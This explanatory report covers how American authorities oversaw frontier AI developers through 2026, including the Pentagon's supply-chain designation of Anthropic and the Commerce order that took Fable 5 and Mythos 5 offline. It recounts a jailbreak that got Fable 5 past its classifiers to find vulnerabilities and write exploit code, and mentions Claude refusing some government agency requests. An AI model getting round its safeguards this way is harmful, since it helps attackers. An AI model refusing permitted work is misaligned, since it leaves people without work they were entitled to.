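# How governments oversee frontier AI developers: the cases of 2026

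## How a government can hold an AI developer to account

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Public authorities dealt most in 2026 with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google, Meta and xAI are also frontier developers. All five are American, and for most of their history no government had rules specifically for them. The number of authorities taking an interest in them has since grown quickly. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring listed state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission, congressional committees, state legislators and foreign bodies among those investigating alleged harms.

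### Models and agents

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer trains the model on huge quantities of text, code and images, in a process that adjusts the weights little by little to improve the outputs. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, the developer's engineers cannot look up in them what the model will do in a given situation. Both the engineers and government officials have to test the model to find out.

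Whether a model counts as "frontier" is a matter of degree, so lawmakers usually set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set an early and influential threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The order also covered computing clusters able to perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach the training threshold.

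Agents are systems built on such models that "can automate complex tasks on behalf of users", in the words of NIST, the American standards agency. A developer connects a model to tools such as a web browser or a command line and gives it a goal. The model then works step by step, using the result of each step as new input. This matters for oversight because an agent can delete a file or enter someone else's computer without a person having to act on its output, as someone must before a chatbot's bad answer does harm. Crowell & Moring cite recent breaches by agents as one reason concern about AI safety has grown.

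### Six things an authority can do

Governments have long experience of supervising companies whose products can hurt people. Their tools come down to six.

| What the authority does | An example from another industry | The equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Demands information | Drug companies must tell the US Food and Drug Administration about serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days | Handing over test results, training plans or reports of incidents |
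| Tests or inspects | Food inspectors walk into a restaurant kitchen unannounced | Letting officials probe a model or examine the company's security |
| Orders a change | A road-safety regulator makes a carmaker recall cars and replace faulty airbags | Adding a safeguard or correcting a public claim |
| Stops the product | Aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 | Delaying a release or switching a model off |
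| Penalises | An American court fined Volkswagen 2.8 billion dollars in 2017 over software that cheated emissions tests | Paying a fine or damages |
| Refuses to buy | A city bars a builder that padded its bills from bidding for the next school | Losing government contracts |

The tools depend on each other more than the table shows. Volkswagen's cars passed official laboratory tests for years because their software detected the test and cut emissions while it lasted. University engineers began to uncover the deception when they measured exhaust emissions on the open road. American regulators had the power to test and to punish throughout, but they lacked the information that would have prompted them to use those powers.

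Unlike the other measures, refusing to buy can be used against a developer that has broken no law. It hurts the developer only to the extent that the developer wants the government's business or other customers follow the government's lead. A government can also order a developer to stop offering a model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off within hours, but if it has published the weights, anyone may have kept a copy, and the order doesn't affect those copies.

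### Binding obligations and voluntary commitments

A binding obligation is an enforceable duty under a law, order or contract, while a voluntary commitment is a promise that a company can withdraw. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) list how voluntary commitments can fail when there is no penalty for breaking them: a company may decline to take part, take part in name only, do half of what it promised, or do it in a way that no outsider can verify. They also argue that voluntary commitments let companies try different methods, free them from designing everything around minimising legal risk, and can cover countries with very different legal systems.

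These advantages matter because methods for testing AI are still immature, and a detailed statute can lock in a poor one. The weakness of a voluntary system is that developers can stay out of it, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to. After President Trump set up a voluntary pre-release review of advanced models in June 2026, the Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) of gaps "if major developers decline to participate".

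Anthropic keeps its voluntary commitments and its legal duties in separate documents. On its transparency page, it calls its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, its "voluntary safety policy". It says it uses a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, to comply with California's frontier AI law and other regulatory requirements. The company says the voluntary policy reflects what it believes best practice should be, even where this goes beyond or differs from what regulators require. It revised that policy in February 2026. A company can tighten or loosen such a policy on its own, which it cannot do with California's statute.

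The line between voluntary promises and legal duties is not perfectly sharp. A company that advertises a safety promise while breaking it may be deceiving its customers, which consumer-protection law already forbids. That law gives some voluntary promises legal weight once a company has made them, but it does not require a company to promise anything.

### Why the developer knows more

A developer holds the weights, the training data, the logs of its agents' actions and its own test results. It also has unreleased models that the public may not know about. A government authority usually starts with the finished product and whatever the company has chosen to publish. Even when officials get access to a model, the developer normally knows better which questions bring out its worst behaviour, and it may have moved on to the next version by the time officials finish examining it.

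Wang and colleagues tried to measure how much of this gap an outsider can close using the public record. They divided the eight commitments that companies had made to the White House from 2023 on into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Anthropic was among the six companies that scored at least 60%. The average score for protecting model weights against theft was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

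Wang and colleagues gave a zero wherever they found insufficient public evidence, so a zero does not prove that a company broke its word. With one exception, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence. Some had good reason not to publish it, since a detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief. Others largely do not develop models, so the promise barely applied to them. The low scores therefore mix broken promises with unreported good conduct. Readers cannot tell the two apart from the public record, but someone with a right to inspect the companies could.

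Another difficulty, which no right of access removes, is that a company can only disclose what it knows, and that can be less than the authority needs. Developers learn what their models can do by testing them, so a company may honestly not know about a danger it never tested for.

### From pledges to institutes, 2023 to 2025

The American government began with voluntary commitments. On 21 July 2023, President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House, according to AGORA's copy of the announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The seven companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other, to protect their model weights, and to publish reports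 on their models' capabilities and limits. Other commitments covered matters such as marking AI-made images and research on bias.

The terms of the voluntary commitments were loose. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Officials created no mechanism to monitor compliance. The same document calls the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and they were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action". Apple joined in July 2024.

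The first binding duty came on 30 October 2023, in Executive Order 14110. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets a president direct industry for national defence and survey what it can produce. He told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a model above the threshold. Three matters had to go into them:

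- the company's training activities, current and planned, and how it protected them against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and possessed the weights, and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, including tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, found and exploited software flaws, or could copy itself.

Owners of large computing clusters had to report where these were and how powerful.

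The government took time to put the duty into practice. In January 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said her department was using the Act for a survey that would require companies to report each new large language model and its safety data. She did not say what the government might do with the answers, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn US Government*. The department's export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security, ran a pilot survey and then, in September 2024, proposed a permanent rule that would have made the reports quarterly (*Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024). That autumn the department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) stated that developers had reported test results,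 training plans and computing clusters, but it named no company and gave no results.

The rule was still only a proposal in November 2024. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order, including its instruction to collect the reports (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Because Biden had created the duty by executive order, his successor could end it the same way.

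Testing bodies proved more durable than the reporting duty, perhaps because they asked less of the companies. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. During the summit, Vice President Harris and Raimondo announced an American institute within the Commerce Department. The American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, and it carried out a joint pre-release test with its British counterpart. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out other frontier companies.

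The American institute continued after the change of president, but under a new name. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. Neither institute could force a developer to hand over a model.

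At the end of 2025, the American federal government relied mainly on cooperation. Binding duties written for frontier developers were coming from California, whose law took effect in January 2026, and from the European Union's AI Act. Federal policy remained voluntary through 2026, including the White House Accord that six companies signed in September. In a survey of the American rules, the lawyer Jonathan Tam contrasts this approach with the firmer obligations in the states and notes that several bipartisan bills for mandatory federal requirements had not yet become law.

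### Five questions for every case

When a government is said to have "acted" on an AI company, it may have done anything from sending a polite letter to ordering a shutdown. Readers can distinguish these actions by asking five questions, which they can try first on the reporting duty Biden imposed on AI developers.

1. **What legal power did the authority use?** A power made for another purpose can be quick to use and easy to challenge or undo. Biden used a defence-production statute, through an order that his successor could cancel alone.

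2. **What did the authority learn, and from whom?** A developer, an independent tester, an employee and a victim will give different accounts of one event. The Commerce Department learned of test results and training plans from the developers themselves.

3. **Could it check what it was told?** Checking takes access, and also staff who can make sense of what they find. The Defense Production Act does allow inspections, but in the section on frontier models Biden asked only for "information, reports, or records".

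4. **Could it stop the conduct?** That section gave officials no say over whether a company trained or released a model. A developer could report an alarming test result and go ahead.

5. **What would refusal have cost the company?** The price may be a fine, a lost contract, a court order or merely a bad headline, and its weight depends on the size of the company. For wilfully refusing to report, the Defense Production Act provides a fine of at most 10,000 dollars, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would mean nothing to a frontier developer, though its executives might take the prison term more seriously.

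## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic disagreed over what the military could do with Claude. The department declared the company a risk to national security, and Anthropic sued. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest public account of the dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin reviewed the emails, letters and memos both sides had filed.

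### The contract and the two refused uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through other companies' platforms. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

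Anthropic's customers accept a usage policy, a contract term that lists what they may not do with the model. The military's version was looser than the public's. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not alter or switch off a model after handing it over.

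In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction on Claude's use and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the same provision into any contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. For three months its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

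Amodei wrote that Claude was banned from lethal autonomous warfare because it was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He defended the surveillance ban by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

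Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that work without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The department and Anthropic disagreed over who should set limits on these uses. The department thought Congress and the courts had already done so. Anthropic thought the law on surveillance left too much open, so a promise to obey it was not enough.

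### From the deadline to the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He added that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

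Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth told his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

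Civilian agencies complied within days. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access to Claude, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to remove it from an internal website.

The paperwork for the designation came afterwards. Michael's four-page memo justifying it is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March, the same day Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

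### What a designation does

A supply-chain risk designation keeps a company's products out of certain government purchases, whether the company sells them itself or another contractor builds them into something else. It carries no fine and doesn't stop the company from selling to the public. A contractor whose software for the Pentagon includes Claude has to remove Claude or risk breaching its contract.

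Hegseth relied on two statutes, and challenges to them go to different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence procurement power from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| The risk | That "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | That someone may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it; the definition does not require an adversary |
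| Court | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Section 3252 covers only sensitive systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons. Before using it, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

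Hegseth's post went much further than this. Taken literally, it barred a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. As Lin pointed out, section 3252 gives the secretary no power over such dealings or over what other agencies buy.

### The California case

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (Chambers, *The Department's War with Anthropic*). Lawyers disagreed about what the injunction covered. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Breaking Defense (2026) that some colleagues thought it did not cover the section 4713 designation, though he could also see a reading in which it did. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

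In August, Lin based her final ruling mainly on free speech. A company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

Government lawyers argued that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had turned down the contract terms quietly. Lin was not persuaded. The department had worked under the restrictions for about two years while it vetted and praised the company, and she found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record before newspapers reported the dispute.

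The timing is weaker evidence than Lin suggested, because Hegseth had already set the deadline and tied it to the contract terms before Amodei published his refusal. Lin also read Hegseth's complaint that Anthropic tried to "strong-arm" the military as a complaint about publicity, although he attacked the company's terms of service in the same post. Michael's memo is stronger evidence. He listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had become unacceptable.

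Michael also wrote in the memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic's officers replied in sworn declarations that the company can't access or alter a model after delivering it, and can only replace it with a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and stopped pressing the point. It argued instead that a future model might arrive with hidden flaws, but conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

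This mistake became part of the ruling on due process. Lin held that Anthropic could easily have cleared it up if the department had told the company its concerns and let it respond before the ban. She also found the government's behaviour inconsistent. Three days before he declared Anthropic a threat to national security, Hegseth had considered declaring it essential to national security. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and according to news reports the National Security Agency began using it.

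Anthropic won four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The fifth, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, failed. Lin permanently blocked the section 3252 designation, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports, but left the department free to choose another supplier.

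Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's agenda, had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer agreed that judges should review national-security claims and that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business. But he objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a vendor they depend on reserves control over lawful military uses.

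### The Washington case

The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to that worry from the start. On 8 April, three judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they reviewed it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the military gets vital technology during a war. The United States was then fighting Iran. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas said it might not work in the ways the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

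Judges Katsas and Rao upheld the designation on 25 September. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work which the department considered authorised and necessary, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The two judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". But they read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, so a company could meet the statute's definition regardless of its motive.

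The majority upheld the designation without needing all the facts Michael had claimed. The government had dropped its argument that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. They also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests. The best-documented refusals occurred in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

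Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The two courts applied different statutes, so they can disagree without either having misread its own. Section 3252 requires sabotage by an adversary, and an open refusal to drop a contract term is hard to describe that way. The statute before the D.C. court includes the looser words "otherwise manipulate." But the D.C. majority also rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process claims, and there the courts do conflict, because both applied the same Constitution. Lin found that a chance to respond would have exposed the department's technical error, while the D.C. majority thought it would not have changed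 Hegseth's decision.

A military buyer has good reason to care about its supplier's intentions, since tests may miss a flaw in a model that appears only in unusual conditions. But that concern applies to every developer, and all of them, like Anthropic, train their models to refuse some requests. If such refusals count as manipulation, the department could designate any developer whose terms it disliked. The majority also relied on the unresolved contract dispute, which narrows the ruling slightly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had filed a brief for Anthropic, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors with more uncertainty.

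### Where the lawsuits stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. It argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". A week later the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians filed in support (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

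The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. He based this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, too few to make the forecast reliable.

At the start of December, one designation had been struck down and the other was still in force. The remaining designation lets the department remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Civilian agencies can buy from Anthropic because Lin blocked Trump's wider ban and the Washington ruling did not reinstate it.

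The department has not softened its position. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, which Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes at length, Michael said that Anthropic's products were "definitely" a risk and complained that its terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. His complaint covers more uses than the two in the court record, according to which Anthropic had agreed to give up most of its other restrictions.

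### The state as customer

Anthropic stood to lose far more than the 200-million-dollar agreement. The company told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred corporate customers contacted it in alarm. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons. These claims come from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to stress the damage, but the government did not show that they were wrong.

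It is impossible to say how much harm a lasting ban would have done, because Lin suspended most of the ban within a month. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at a valuation of almost two trillion dollars. By then the surviving designation covered only defence work, and investors had known of it for months.

Hegseth used procurement statutes rather than any safety law, which let him act within days and without first hearing the company. He used them to get restrictions removed, including one that Anthropic defended by saying its model was not reliable enough to kill people unsupervised. A different secretary could use the same purchasing power to demand more testing or stricter safeguards. A government's demands on its suppliers depend on what it wants to buy, and a military's desire for a capable weapon can conflict with the public's interest in safety.

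As a customer, the department had the right to test each model before using it, which few regulators have. It made little use of that right in its decision. The record contains no explanation of why the department's own testing could not have caught the hidden biases that Michael feared, and in his memo he misstated a basic fact about how Claude runs on the department's systems.

The pressure also had limits. Anthropic did not give in, and the department's threat to stop buying Claude was not very convincing while it still needed the product. According to the CNBC reporting in Freedom Bunker, the military used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed.

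OpenAI's position suggests that the limits may not have been the only obstacle. It announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The company says its contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei, whose company had just lost the Pentagon as a customer to OpenAI, dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater". OpenAI's summary of its contracts does not make clear who decides whether an operation violates one of these limits, which had been the central question for Hegseth.

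Even at its widest, the ban left Anthropic free to train new models and sell them to anyone who did no business with the government. The June 2026 order restricted that freedom by taking two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline.

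## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before it could let any foreign national use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all its customers, Americans included. It had already lost government business because of the Pentagon's designation, but the Commerce order led it to withdraw a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national-security reasons.

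### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and that model is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. It set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

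Before Fable 5 launched, American officials, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An unnamed person close to the company claimed that the government had also approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic did not need that approval, because the executive order on pre-release testing that President Trump had issued a week earlier was voluntary.

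The events that led to the order began at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Researchers there found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials while talking to them about something else, Fortune (2026) reported. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because cyberattacks threaten the financial system. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all developers' frontier models. A source in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* said instead that Amazon was responding to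 the administration's request for feedback. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

By Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were meeting about the model. Officials then tried to reach Dario Amodei and later told reporters they had learned he was at a wellness retreat. He took the call after about 75 minutes, according to Digital Today, citing Politico.

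Amodei argued that the problem was narrow, but Bessent and Cairncross were not persuaded. A White House official later told reporters that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that the two men felt they had "proof". They urged Amodei to withdraw the model voluntarily and fix it with the government. He asked for more time and information but promised nothing, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) attributes this version to a White House official and others in the administration.

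The two sides disagree about how long Anthropic had. Administration officials said they tried for about 24 hours to persuade the company. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. The officials may have been counting from Jassy's warning on Thursday, when Anthropic was not yet involved in the discussions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and late that night Anthropic announced that it had cut off all customers' access to the models.

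### An export licence for using a model

Lutnick signed the letter on behalf of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for his department. It was an "is informed" letter, an unpublished notice in which the bureau tells one company that it needs a licence for something the general rules allow without one. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the bureau has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China.

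Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the bureau demand a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

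The licence requirement covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export". Lutnick set no end date for the requirement and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violating it.

The department did not publish this letter either, but Reuters and Bloomberg obtained copies. In *BIS's legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access* (16 June 2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock wrote that he had read the letter but that its text was not yet public. Anthropic's customers first learned of the order from Anthropic.

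Mayer Brown's lawyers doubted that the law extended that far. The bureau had never treated an AI model as a controlled technology. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration had covered model weights, but nobody was exporting weights in this case. When a user in Toronto types a question to Fable 5, the model stays on its server and only an answer crosses the border. The bureau had told companies in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the bureau power over such use, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power.

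Mayer Brown's lawyers found some factual support for Lutnick's fear. Given what Anthropic and others had reported about the models' hacking skills, a foreign intelligence service would plausibly want them. But the lawyers questioned the remedy, because Lutnick used a regulation about the spies of a few named countries to keep out people such as a Canadian paralegal.

### Why Americans lost access too

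The order did not bar Americans from using either model, but Anthropic says it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it could not serve Americans without also serving foreigners. A company typically has a user's email address, payment card and IP address, none of which proves citizenship. Blocking foreign locations would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States.

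Business customers made the problem harder. Many build Claude into their own software, which automatically sends requests to Anthropic for whoever is using it. Greenberg Traurig warned clients that one foreign employee using a coding tool connected to Fable 5 could amount to a deemed export. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. It took effect immediately and carried criminal penalties, and a filter that was right most of the time would still have left the company breaking the law every day.

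With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic could have checked passports or served only customers it had vetted. The government later took the second approach with Mythos 5, approving a list of organisations and exempting their foreign employees. Anthropic therefore shut the models down both because the order was broad and because the company had only hours to comply. Lutnick's order led to a worldwide recall, although the law he used gives him no explicit power to recall anything.

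### What officials feared, and whether they were right

Lutnick wrote in the letter that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. He offered no facts to support this, according to Bloomberg's report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Other officials gave reporters further reasons. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that one official said the jailbreak had alarmed the administration and the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

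Each of these worries has a different remedy. Anthropic could repair a safeguard, but only the government could secure its own computers. If the problem was a partner with Chinese ties, Anthropic could have dropped that partner without affecting Fable 5.

The public could not judge the central piece of evidence, Amazon's paper, because it was not public, as Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) noted in *Cybersecurity vets protest 'dangerous' US government ban on Anthropic's most powerful models*. On the day of the order, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the order, but it was not yet certain.

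Anthropic's main reply was that the jailbreak had produced nothing special. It later tested other models on the same material and says that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It also says that all eight models it tried, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, and nobody without Amazon's report can repeat them. There is some outside support, though. In *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar told Sy and Hudgins that many security experts who had seen the report thought other models could do similar things and that the government had overreacted.

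Even if the tests are accurate, they show only that the results Amazon obtained were harmless. Fable 5's safeguards are meant to block abilities that Haiku does not have, and an official might reasonably worry that a method that produced harmless results could also produce dangerous ones. Anthropic responded by sorting jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something that the classifiers block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic put Amazon's finding in the minor group and said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. To rebut this, the government would have needed to show that the method could unlock more than Amazon's results did. Officials cited the NSA's review but did not release it.

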